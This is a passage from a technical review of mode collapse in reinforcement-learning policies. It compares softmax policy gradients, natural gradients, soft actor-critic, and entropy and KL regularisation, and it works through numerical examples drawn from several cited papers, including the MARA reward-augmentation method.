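| 63 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 93% | 7% | 0.04% | 0.9996 |
| 69,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.0007% | 0.999993 |

All three methods raise the return to 1, but two keep both routes and only the third collapses. This supports Lochab and colleagues' main claim that, for tied outcomes, the collapse comes from combining softmax logits with the ordinary gradient. However, it counts against part of their explanation, because no sampling took place here and an initial lead still grew, so noise is needed only to break a perfect tie.

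The collapse is also slow. In the long run, the ratio of left's probability to right's grows only as the square root of time, because the updates to both logits are proportional to p₃, which falls to about 1/(2t). Left's rise from 78% to 99% takes more than a thousand times as long as its rise from 50% to 78%, and adds less than 0.01 to the return. GRPO moves faster because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as mistakes become rare. With very large groups, GRPO would follow the same path, but the ratio would grow in proportion to time.

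### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their paper contains two different laws. According to its abstract, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes linearly in their reward difference, whatever the optimisation algorithm:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j

This law holds for the natural gradient. For two equally good outcomes its right-hand side is zero, so their ratio never changes. The theorem in the body of the paper is about the ordinary gradient and has p_i a_i − p_j a_j on the right, where a is the advantage. Only this second law produces collapse between tied outcomes. The paper infers that the ratio then grows exponentially, but that would require the advantages to stay large, and in the robot's case they shrink as the probability of the dead end falls to zero.

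The laws also differ when rewards are unequal. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the exact softmax gradient reaches the best action from any starting point. Sinha and colleagues' claim that the initial values of p_i a_i determine which outcome wins is therefore wrong for this gradient. After t steps, the shortfall in return is at most a constant divided by c²t, where c is the best action's lowest probability during training.

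In the previous section's example, an outcome with reward 0.9 starts at 60%, the best outcome, with reward 1, starts at 10%, and worthless outcomes share the rest. If the worthless outcomes count as one, the best outcome first falls to about 5.5% while the 0.9 outcome climbs to 93%. But the difference between their values of exp(−z), which would stay constant if their rewards were equal, shrinks steadily. The best outcome overtakes the other after roughly 230 units of time, compared with 18 under the natural gradient, and then continues towards 100%.

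If the run were stopped at 100 units, its policy would have collapsed onto the second-best outcome. The small c in the bound reflects such delays. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converged quickly from starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, but they call 1%, 5% and 94% a bad start, although the two policies are almost the same.

When rewards differ, maximizing expected return means concentrating on the single best outcome. The natural gradient also converges to that outcome, and does so exponentially fast. Changing the update rule can therefore keep a policy spread across tied outcomes, but it can't preserve outcomes that are slightly worse than the best. Keeping those requires changing the objective, for example with the inverse probability scaling that Sinha and colleagues propose.

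### How sampling forces a commitment

The natural gradient may be a simple way to prevent collapse among ties, but only when gradients are exact, and real training has to estimate them from samples. This limitation matters because the method is close to current practice. Mei, Dai and colleagues describe it as the prototype for methods such as PPO.

When the policy samples one action per update, the standard estimate of the reward is r/p for the sampled action, where r is its reward and p is its probability under the policy, and zero for all the others. Dividing by p makes the estimate correct on average, because it scales up the rewards of rarely sampled actions. Since the other actions are estimated at zero, any sampled action with a positive reward gains probability, even if it is a poor one.

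Suppose two actions both earn 1, start at 50% each, and the learning rate is 1. The first action sampled has its logit raised by 1/0.5 = 2, which lifts its probability to 88%. Sampling it a second time raises the probability to 96%, and a third time to 98%. There is about an 82% chance that the other action is never sampled. With exact gradients, the split would have stayed at 50/50.

Mei, Dai and colleagues prove more generally that, in problems with a single best action, the sampled natural gradient can converge to any action, including the worst, with positive probability. They describe a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating. The ordinary softmax gradient is safer here because its shortfall goes to zero in probability even when it learns from samples. The ranking of the two methods therefore reverses when sampled gradients replace exact ones.

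They explain the difference by the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of all other actions would fall if an algorithm sampled the same action forever. If that probability falls faster than 1/t, as it does under the sampled natural gradient, the chances of sampling a different action add up to a finite number, and the policy may never try one. They also prove that an algorithm with no outside information about which action is best either improves no faster than 1/t or risks failing to find the best action.

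The usual way to make an update less committal is to subtract a baseline from the reward, that is, a reference value such as the policy's average reward. Textbooks present baselines as a way to reduce noise, but *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that they can also determine which policy training ends with. With a fixed negative baseline, the natural gradient may settle permanently on the worse of two actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that using the policy's current average reward as the baseline restores convergence to an optimal policy.

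A baseline also helps with ties. In the example with two equal actions, the average reward is 1, so both advantages are zero and the policy stays at 50/50. But while the policy still makes mistakes, a lucky run of samples can favour one good action over another.

### An actor-critic that stays near the most random optimum

A critic can also get round the problem, because it estimates the return Q(s,a) of every action, including those the policy has not just sampled. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies one of the simplest such algorithms, in which the actor adds a small multiple of these estimates to its logits. The algorithm has no entropy bonus and no forced exploration, and it learns from one unbroken sequence of experience.

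If the estimates were exact and there were only one state, this would be the natural gradient starting from equal probabilities, and it would end with an even split among the best actions. Hu and colleagues prove a weaker version of this for many states and estimated values. Let π̄ be the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses evenly among all the best actions in each state. With high probability, every policy π that occurs during training satisfies

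KL(π̄ ‖ π) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions, γ is the discount, and the divergence is averaged over the states that π̄ visits. The right-hand side does not grow with the length of training. A policy that dropped one of the best actions entirely would have an infinite divergence, so the theorem rules that out.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that maximising expected return must end in complete collapse, but it is a weak guarantee of useful variety. With two actions and γ = 0, the bound on divergence from an even split is 1.69. A 99/1 policy has a divergence of only 1.61, so even a policy that fits this report's description of a collapsed robot satisfies the bound. With γ = 0.9, the bound is above 100, which allows probabilities far too small to matter.

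The proof also requires a very accurate critic. The critic takes on the order of t² steps of experience for each of the actor's t updates, and getting within ε of the best return takes about 1/ε¹⁶ steps in total. The theorem also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features the algorithm uses. We can conclude little from it about a neural network whose critic is often wrong.

### Losing variety after reaching perfect accuracy

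Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study collapse in a setting between the toy example and a full language model. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Given a start and a target, the model writes a list of nodes and receives a reward of 1 if each step follows a connection in the network and the path reaches the target. Many pairs of nodes have several valid paths.

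Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling before and after that point, until the model produced only one path for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs then fell as training continued, so the loss of variety hurt even users who wanted just one path.

Wang and colleagues prove that at perfect accuracy the expected distance from an even choice among valid next steps never falls from one update to the next. This is compatible with Lochab and colleagues' result that the exact gradient is zero at that point. Individual updates are still nonzero, because the version of the algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse has no baseline and reinforces every correct path it samples.

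Suppose the policy picks left 62.5% of the time and right 37.5%. Sampling left raises left's logit by 0.375 times the learning rate and lowers right's by the same amount. Sampling right moves them in the opposite direction by 0.625 times the learning rate. These changes cancel on average, so the logits wander at random, which on average moves the policy away from an even split. Near either extreme, the policy almost always samples the favoured action, and each such sample changes the logits very little, so the policy tends to get stuck there. Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward would stop the wandering once accuracy is perfect.

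Adding a KL penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Wang and colleagues had better results with Q-learning, which trains each logit to predict a value instead of raising it whenever a sample succeeds, so a logit stops changing once its prediction is right. They gave the model a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each step that didn't follow a real connection, and proved that the logits of all valid next steps then converge to 1. When they rewarded only complete correct paths, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The method therefore needs feedback on individual steps, which is easy to give for a known network but much harder to give for a mathematical argument.

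### The proposal to limit how much one reward can teach

A forum post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposes a more radical change. The standard one-step advantage compares what happened with the value V of the state:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Their version, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), replaces the last term with the value of the particular action taken:

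A = r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

Once Q matches an action's reward, taking that action again produces no update, so the reward can move the policy only a limited amount.

In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5. It starts at 50/50, and each value estimate is set to the latest reward. Under the standard rule, the probability of "wedding" rises to 73%, 82%, 88% and eventually 100%. Under ACTDE, the logit for "wedding" rises by 1 and the logit for "party" by 0.5, and the updates then stop, with "wedding" at 62%.

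ACTDE's final policy gives each action a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r), which is the policy the exact natural gradient would reach after one unit of time. For the robot, this gives 57% left, 34% right and 8% dead end. The two good routes keep their 5:3 ratio, but one trip in twelve still fails, and more training would not reduce that failure rate. ACTDE preserves variety because it does not maximise expected return.

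A commenter on the post objects to this, arguing that an agent certain of the best option should take it nearly every time. Turner replies that reward should shape how a system makes decisions and need not mark what is best. The post also attributes the collapse to value estimates that swing up and down, while a commenter attributes the swings to a constant learning rate and denies that they cause collapse. The mathematics supports the commenter, because even with exact values, "wedding" has a positive advantage until its probability reaches 100%. Since "wedding" earns more than "party", this is ordinary optimisation rather than the loss of an equally good alternative.

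The experiments give the proposal little support. Einhorn trained a small transformer on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where the best strategy is to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned this immediately. Over ten trials, ACTDE at first alternated with high probability but then drifted back towards random play, and the authors suspect it was heading for a uniform policy. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the models did not learn to play. Turner says later evidence made him less inclined to blame training from human feedback for mode collapse in language models, though he stands by the analysis under its stated assumptions.

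## The case for entropy: maximum-entropy learning and soft actor-critic

Expected return is the same however a policy divides its choices among equally good actions. Advocates of maximum-entropy learning replace it with an objective that scores an even split higher than an uneven one. Williams and Peng introduced the entropy term in 1991 for a different reason. According to *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), they wanted to keep training from getting trapped in a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

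### The best policy for one decision

In symbols, the maximum-entropy objective is

J_α(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))]

With the temperature α at zero, this is the ordinary expected return. For a single decision, in which action a has value Q(a), the objective is

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − α Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

To find the policy that maximises it, consider a policy π* whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α):

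π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α)

Rearranging gives Q(a) = α log π*(a) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy, and its score is α log Z.

Two actions with the same value have the same exponential and therefore the same probability. For the robot at the wall, left and right are each worth 1 and the dead end is worth 0. At a temperature of 0.2, the optimal policy goes left 49.8% of the time, right 49.8%, and into the dead end 0.3%. With the entropy bonus included, a policy that always goes left scores 1, a 99/1 split between left and right scores 1.01, and an even split scores 1.14.

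The optimum is also the same wherever training starts. However, the robot would occasionally choose badly, entering the dead end on 16% of its trips at a temperature of 1. The even split also requires an exact tie in value, because the exponential magnifies any gap.

### Entropy in later choices

Over several steps, the value of an action has to include the entropy of the choices that follow it. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* gives the two soft Bellman equations that define these values:

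Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s) corresponds to α log Z in the one-step problem. The optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). The equations are "soft" because V is a smoothed maximum of Q over actions, which approaches the true maximum as α goes to zero. Repeatedly applying the two equations to an initial guess converges to the correct values. For continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, an integral replaces the sum.

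An entropy bonus in PPO encourages randomness only in the current choice, because PPO's critic predicts only the task reward. The same is true in GRPO, because its advantages come from the scores of finished answers. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls the bonus in the policy update an entropy cost, and entropy included in the value an entropy reward. Only the entropy reward can favour an action because it leads to states where the policy is more random.

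Suppose a robot chooses between two doors. Behind door A are two paths to a charger, and behind door B is one path to another charger. All three paths earn 1, with no discounting. With an entropy bonus, the robot picks each door half the time, because both are worth 1. Under the maximum-entropy objective, door A is worth 1 + α log 2 and door B is worth 1, so the robot picks door A two-thirds of the time, which spreads probability evenly over the three paths. In this case, only the simpler bonus uses the two chargers equally.

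### How soft actor-critic works

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) turned these equations into a practical algorithm for continuous actions. Soft Q-learning, an earlier method from the energy-based paper, needed a complicated procedure to draw actions from exp(Q/α). Later in 2018, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* simplified soft actor-critic and added automatic temperature tuning. The steps below follow that version.

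Soft actor-critic stores each step the policy takes in a replay buffer, as a record of the state, action, reward and next state, and trains on random batches from this buffer. It can use one step many times because the equation for Q(s,a) holds whichever policy chose a, whereas PPO needs fresh data for nearly every update.

Two critic networks, Q₁ and Q₂, are trained separately to predict the soft values. Training pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates are too high by mistake, so the algorithm uses the lower of the two predictions. Haarnoja and colleagues could train a simulated humanoid with one critic, but found that two made training considerably faster.

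Both critics learn to match a soft target:

y = r + γ[min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]

The current policy draws the next action a′ afresh. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the target from shifting too quickly. The term −α log π(a′|s′) estimates the entropy credit from one sample, and is larger for less likely actions. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, α is 0.2, the critics' lower prediction is 1, and the policy chose a′ with probability 0.5. The target is then 1.13, compared with 0.99 without the entropy term.

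The policy update moves π towards the optimal form by minimising

KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s,·)/α)/Z(s))

averaged over states from the buffer. This is a projection, because the policy network can represent only some distributions and the update looks for the closest one. Usually that is a Gaussian, a bell curve with one peak, which limits the policy where two separate actions are good. Since Z does not depend on the policy, the program only has to minimise the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a). The network computes each action from the state and some random noise, so the slope of the critic shows which way to shift the action.

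Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, when values are computed exactly, each projection gives a policy whose soft values are at least as high as the previous policy's. Alternating evaluation and projection then converges to the best policy the network can represent. The proof covers finite action sets and does not extend to neural networks trained on samples.

### Tuning the temperature to a target entropy

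The first version of soft actor-critic had a fixed temperature α and was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform and learned little. When they were too large, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution.

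The later version asks the engineer for a target entropy H̄ instead. It maximises expected return on condition that the policy's average entropy is at least H̄, and adjusts α by gradient descent on

L(α) = α(H(π) − H̄)

α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, gives the same rule in its algorithm listing. Because the target applies to the average across states, the policy can be precise in some states and random in others.

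For continuous actions, entropy can be negative. A uniform choice between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69, while a uniform choice over a fifth of that range has an entropy of −0.92. Yu, Zhang and Xu used −0.92 as the target entropy for each part of a robot arm's action.

Automatic tuning weakens the guarantee for ties. Suppose two actions are equally good and the target entropy is 0.5. An 80/20 split and an even split both meet the target and earn the same return. Meeting the target therefore doesn't reduce return, so α can fall to zero, which removes the pressure towards an even split. A fixed temperature keeps that pressure throughout training.

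### Results and present use

Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which also reuses old data but learns a deterministic policy. Soft actor-critic matched them on the easier simulated control tasks and beat them by a wide margin on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress with a four-legged body or a humanoid. Across five humanoid runs, results varied much more for a deterministic variant of soft actor-critic than for the standard version, which suggests that randomness made training more stable.

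For these scores, the program used the mean of the policy's distribution instead of sampling an action at random, because this usually earned more reward. The benchmarks therefore measured a deterministic version of each policy and could not show whether the trained policy had learned several strategies.

In 2025, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* still described maximum-entropy learning as a leading approach. It also reported that most recent robotics work combined imitation learning with methods such as PPO. The usual reasons for preferring PPO were that it needed less computation, was less sensitive to settings and was easier to customise. For language models, 2026 studies by Sinha and colleagues and by Lochab and colleagues tested adding an entropy bonus to GRPO.

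### Evidence on exploration

The clearest tests of exploration come from soft Q-learning. In one, a simulated snake earned a reward for swimming in either direction, with a larger reward beyond a finish line ahead of it. All of the soft Q-learning runs and 80% of the DDPG runs ended up swimming forward. In another, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages that looked identical at first, one of which was blocked. All of the soft Q-learning runs and 60% of the DDPG runs found the open passage. The researchers designed both tasks to reward keeping several options open, so the results show that entropy can help, but not how often ordinary tasks need it.

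Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, explain one way an entropy term helps. They placed an agent at one end of a 15-tile corridor, with a reward only at the far end. The policy had a single parameter, the probability of trying to go right. When that probability is low, a batch of eight attempts usually contains no success, and the estimated gradient is then zero. The entropy term raises the probability towards one half, which makes success more likely and gives the update a useful direction.

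### Evidence for a smoother landscape

Entropy can also help when the gradient is exact. Ahmed and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. With exact gradients, about 25% of random starting points led to the smaller reward. When they added an entropy term that faded during training, none did. Exact gradients involve no sampling, so the entropy term must have helped by changing the shape of the objective. The objective had a valley of poor policies between the two solutions. Adding entropy and making the policies more random removed it.

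They then varied the randomness of policies for simulated walking robots. In Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster and reached final rewards two to eight times higher. The best learning rate was ten times larger for the most random policies than for the least random. In HalfCheetah, which has similar physics, randomness hardly changed the final result, so the effect of smoothing depends on the task.

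Bolland and colleagues use a car in a valley to show a drawback of smoothing. The valley has two low points, and the lower one gives the larger reward. Without an entropy term, training can get stuck at the higher one. They compare entropy over actions, which soft actor-critic uses, with entropy over the positions the car visits.

| Entropy term | Weight | Second peak in the objective | Return of the policy that maximises the objective |
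|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes | 71.8 |
| Actions | 0.1 | Yes | 69.1 |
| Actions | 0.5 | No | 64.1 |
| Positions | 0.1 | No | 71.7 |

Action entropy removed the unwanted peak only at a weight that reduced the return by more than a tenth. Position entropy removed it with almost no loss of return, but it requires an estimate of how often the policy visits each position, which takes a lot of computation in larger problems. Bolland and colleagues call entropy terms heuristics that engineers shouldn't rely on exclusively, and suggest changing the weight of these terms during training.

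### Evidence on robustness

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added a barrier after training. The maximum-entropy policy often went around the barrier, while the policy from standard training almost always hit it.

They also prove that such policies are robust to limited changes in the rewards and physics of a task. The maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return against an adversary that sees the policy and can then lower the rewards within a limited budget. For changes in physics, they prove a lower bound on the worst-case return, with an adversary's budget at least as large as the policy's entropy. A higher temperature therefore protects against larger changes.

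The result on physics has strict conditions. To protect performance on a reward r, the engineer has to use a fairly high temperature and train on a more pessimistic reward, which is roughly log r if the noise in the environment is the same everywhere. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that maximum-entropy learning can solve any problem of robustness to a set of rewards, given the right training reward. But finding that reward requires solving the robustness problem first.

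*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* reports training a small four-legged robot in the real world, on flat ground, for about two hours. The robot could then walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. The paper credits entropy for this, but the experiment had no comparison robot trained without entropy.

### Evidence that policies keep alternatives

According to the two soft actor-critic papers, the maximum-entropy objective can capture several modes of near-optimal behaviour, but their main experiments measure reward and learning speed. The direct evidence again comes from soft Q-learning. In a test with four goals placed symmetrically around the start, its policy reached all four, while a policy trained with DDPG learned to reach only one.

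These alternatives were useful in later training. The researchers first rewarded a four-legged robot for moving fast in any direction, and soft Q-learning produced a policy that ran in random directions. They then placed the robot in hallways that required one particular direction. The pretrained policy learned these tasks faster than a DDPG policy trained from scratch. Pretraining with DDPG prepared the robot poorly, because the DDPG policy had already settled on an arbitrary direction.

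This is good evidence that maximum-entropy learning can prevent collapse. However, soft Q-learning drew its actions from a network that could represent action distributions with several peaks, so the results may not apply to soft actor-critic with a Gaussian policy.

### Whether training needs the entropy reward

Yu, Zhang and Xu tested which part of soft actor-critic produces its benefits. Their variant SACLite keeps entropy in the policy update but removes it from the critics' target. Another variant, SACZero, keeps entropy in the target but subtracts its running average.

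The first experiment, in a chain of five positions, shows how the entropy reward can go wrong. Each step gives a reward of −0.05, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the far end. At a temperature of 0.2, a uniformly random policy also receives an entropy reward of 0.14 per step, so it gains a net 0.09 for each step it stays in the chain. Soft actor-critic with a fixed temperature hardly ever learned to finish, while both variants learned to do so. Soft actor-critic with automatic temperature tuning also learned to finish, but more slowly.

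A two-legged walking robot showed the same problem. During training with soft actor-critic, it learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, where it could keep collecting entropy rewards without falling. It continued to do this for a while even after the temperature was very small.

SACLite generally did as well as soft actor-critic or better across a wide range of control tasks. It did much better on two of four robot-arm tasks and three of eight DeepMind control suite tasks, and about equally well on four standard locomotion tasks. In a navigation test with an obstacle that appeared only after training, SACLite scored 9.68 and soft actor-critic 9.46, so the entropy reward was not necessary for robustness there.

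These results support including entropy in the policy update, but suggest that crediting future entropy is unnecessary. However, Yu, Zhang and Xu measured return and robustness, not how many different strategies each method retained, so SACLite may still retain fewer.

### When maximum entropy misleads the policy

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* describes a more serious problem, which remains even if training finds the exact optimum. In its example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

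The best plan earns 1 and the bad state always loses 1, so expected return favours the good state. But the agent must choose precisely in the good state, while it can act at random in the bad one. At a temperature of 1, the soft value is about −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one. Soft actor-critic therefore learned to enter the bad state, while PPO learned to enter the good one.

At temperatures below about 0.86, the good state has the higher soft value and the mistake disappears. Crediting entropy only in the policy update, as SACLite does, would also avoid it, because the critics would then value the good state at nearly 1 and the bad state at −1. But the paper proves that similar traps can exist in any task, because adding suitable extra states can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad without changing the policy with the highest expected return.

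Tasks that need precise control seem to contain such traps. PPO beat soft actor-critic at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic flew the drone well with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics. To test the explanation, the researchers trained a second critic without entropy and used its values wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This improved control of the vehicle and the drone, but the researchers consider the method impractical for larger problems.

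The same distortion helped in other tasks. Soft actor-critic beat PPO on Hopper, on a two-link swinging arm and on a navigation task with a wall in front of the goal. In Hopper, it leaned forward at a point where the critic without entropy gave a higher value to a more stable pose, and this risky move led to higher rewards later.

### Undirected randomness

In both the splits and the bad state, the policy earned the entropy bonus without doing anything useful. The entropy term rewards any randomness, whether or not it leads to a different good strategy.

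The earlier example of a tiled floor with two chargers shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching either charger in eight steps, the temperature is 0.1, and there is no discount. There are 70 shortest paths to each charger. A policy that picks evenly among the 70 paths to one charger scores 1.42, while the one-toss policy, which uses both chargers, scores 1.07. The best policy uses all 140 paths and scores 1.49, so exact optimisation would keep both chargers. But the second charger adds only 0.07 to the score, while varying the path to the first adds 0.42. A policy can therefore earn 86% of the available entropy bonus even though it has collapsed onto one charger.

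## The view that entropy and KL penalties aim at a concentrated target

Engineers add entropy bonuses and KL penalties to keep a policy varied. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these terms often fail because the policy that maximises the regularised objective is itself concentrated. Their argument does not rely on drift or sampling noise.

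### The target behind a KL penalty

Let y be a complete output, such as a finished answer, R(y) its reward and π₀ the reference model. The usual objective is

J_β(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Collecting the terms turns this into

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and π* is again the only optimum. If the reference is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and π* is the soft-optimal policy of the previous section with temperature β.

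Earlier papers had already derived this target. GX-Chen and colleagues ask what shape it has, and they find out by comparing two outputs, because Z cancels from the ratio:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

The relative probability of two outputs thus depends only on their rewards, their probabilities under the reference, and β.

### Small gaps in reward

Suppose the reference makes two outputs equally likely, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. With a KL penalty of weight β, the target favours the better output by odds of exp(0.1/β) to 1, which is about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 148 to 1 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.001, a common setting according to GX-Chen and colleagues, the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or roughly 3 × 10⁴³ to 1. An entropy bonus with the same weight gives the same odds.

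*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that regularisation prevents collapse, because the target gives every output some probability if the reference does. But an output with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ will almost certainly never be sampled, so this guarantee has little practical value.

Whether the concentration is a fault depends on the reward. If the second output really is worse, concentrating on the first is what the engineer asked for. But for poems or chat replies, the reward usually comes from another neural network, and a gap of 0.1 between two good replies may be noise. At a low β, that noise determines which reply gets most of the target's probability.

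GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a small policy with 100 possible outputs. At a low β, the policy collapsed onto the output with the highest reward. At a higher β, it covered the good outputs better, though still imperfectly, but also put more probability on poor ones.

### Ties keep the reference model's imbalance

Mathematics training usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1. The reward term then drops out of the probability ratio between two correct answers, so the ratio is the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

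For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 2% of the time, and is wrong the other 68% of the time. At β = 0.5, the target gives A 73%, B 5% and wrong answers 22%. At β = 0.1, it gives A 94% and B 6%, with almost no wrong answers. Lowering β removes almost all the wrong answers, but A remains 15 times as likely as B.

If the rarer output also has the higher reward, β determines which of the two is more likely under the target. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' toy problems, an output with reward 0.75 had a probability of 1.7% under the reference, and an output with reward 1 had a probability of 0.26%. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.13, and in their experiment it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

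An entropy bonus reduces the reference's influence. With a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β+α)) exp(R(y)/(β+α))

If the entropy bonus and KL penalty are equally strong, the optimal policy weights each behaviour by the square root of its reference probability, so reference odds of 15 to 1 between two equally rewarded behaviours become 3.9 to 1. With an entropy bonus alone, the odds are even. The reference's imbalance is therefore an argument against KL penalties, but the exaggeration of small reward gaps is an argument against both KL penalties and entropy bonuses.

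### Why a forward KL penalty does not restore coverage

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is the reverse KL, and swapping its arguments gives the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π). Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering, which suggests using a forward penalty to keep variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this description applies to a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target exactly, and both divergences are then zero.

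Switching to a forward penalty also changes the target itself. If the reference already gives some probability to a best output, the new optimum is

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so methods A and B again keep their odds of 15 to 1.

When rewards are unequal, the forward penalty concentrates the policy less than the paper's summary suggests. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the odds in favour of the first are 2.4 to 1 at β = 0.1, 10 to 1 at 0.02, and 200 to 1 at 0.001. The policy at 0.001 has still collapsed, but far less than one with odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1.

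*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty with the reward changed to −β log(Λ − R), plus a constant. This change preserves the order of the rewards and keeps equal rewards equal, so it cannot even out the probabilities of behaviours with the same reward.

The forward penalty may still protect rare answers better during training. In the example with methods A and B, dropping B would raise the reverse KL by only 0.06 but make the forward KL infinite. This may help explain the results in the published version of *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which proposes other divergences as a remedy for lost variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that Li, Zhou and colleagues' forward-KL version improved accuracy both on single attempts and over many attempts.

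A separate proposal uses the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), to measure the distance from the target to the policy, not as a penalty. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL to the target, which lets a model concentrate on some likely regions and neglect others. They tested a range of divergences between the reverse and forward KL, and those closer to the forward KL gave more variety but somewhat less precision.

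GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of reward maximisation with a forward KL penalty towards the reference is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising KL(π*‖π) would mean imitating samples from π*, which nobody can draw directly. Sampling many answers, keeping the good ones and training on them approximates this. *Beyond Mode Collapse* adds its group-level approximation of KL(π*‖π) to ordinary reward maximisation. All these methods can bring a policy closer to its target, but a policy that perfectly matches a concentrated target will also be concentrated.

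### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that the target becomes even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold τ for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, it picks the one most likely under the reference as the anchor, z. Every good output y then receives the reward

R̄(y) = R(z) + β[log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

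Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example with two methods, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 15 = 1.27, which exactly offsets its lower probability under the reference. The target then gives each method half the probability. All outputs above the threshold end up equally probable, so small gaps between their original rewards no longer have an effect.

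In the first test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer if it was correctly formatted. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often.

In the second test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests, with a neural network as the judge. They then sampled ten answers to each of a set of new creative questions, and a second judge scored the answers. RLOO is similar to GRPO, and MARA used the same kind of algorithm.

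| | Score from second judge | Distinct answers out of ten | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
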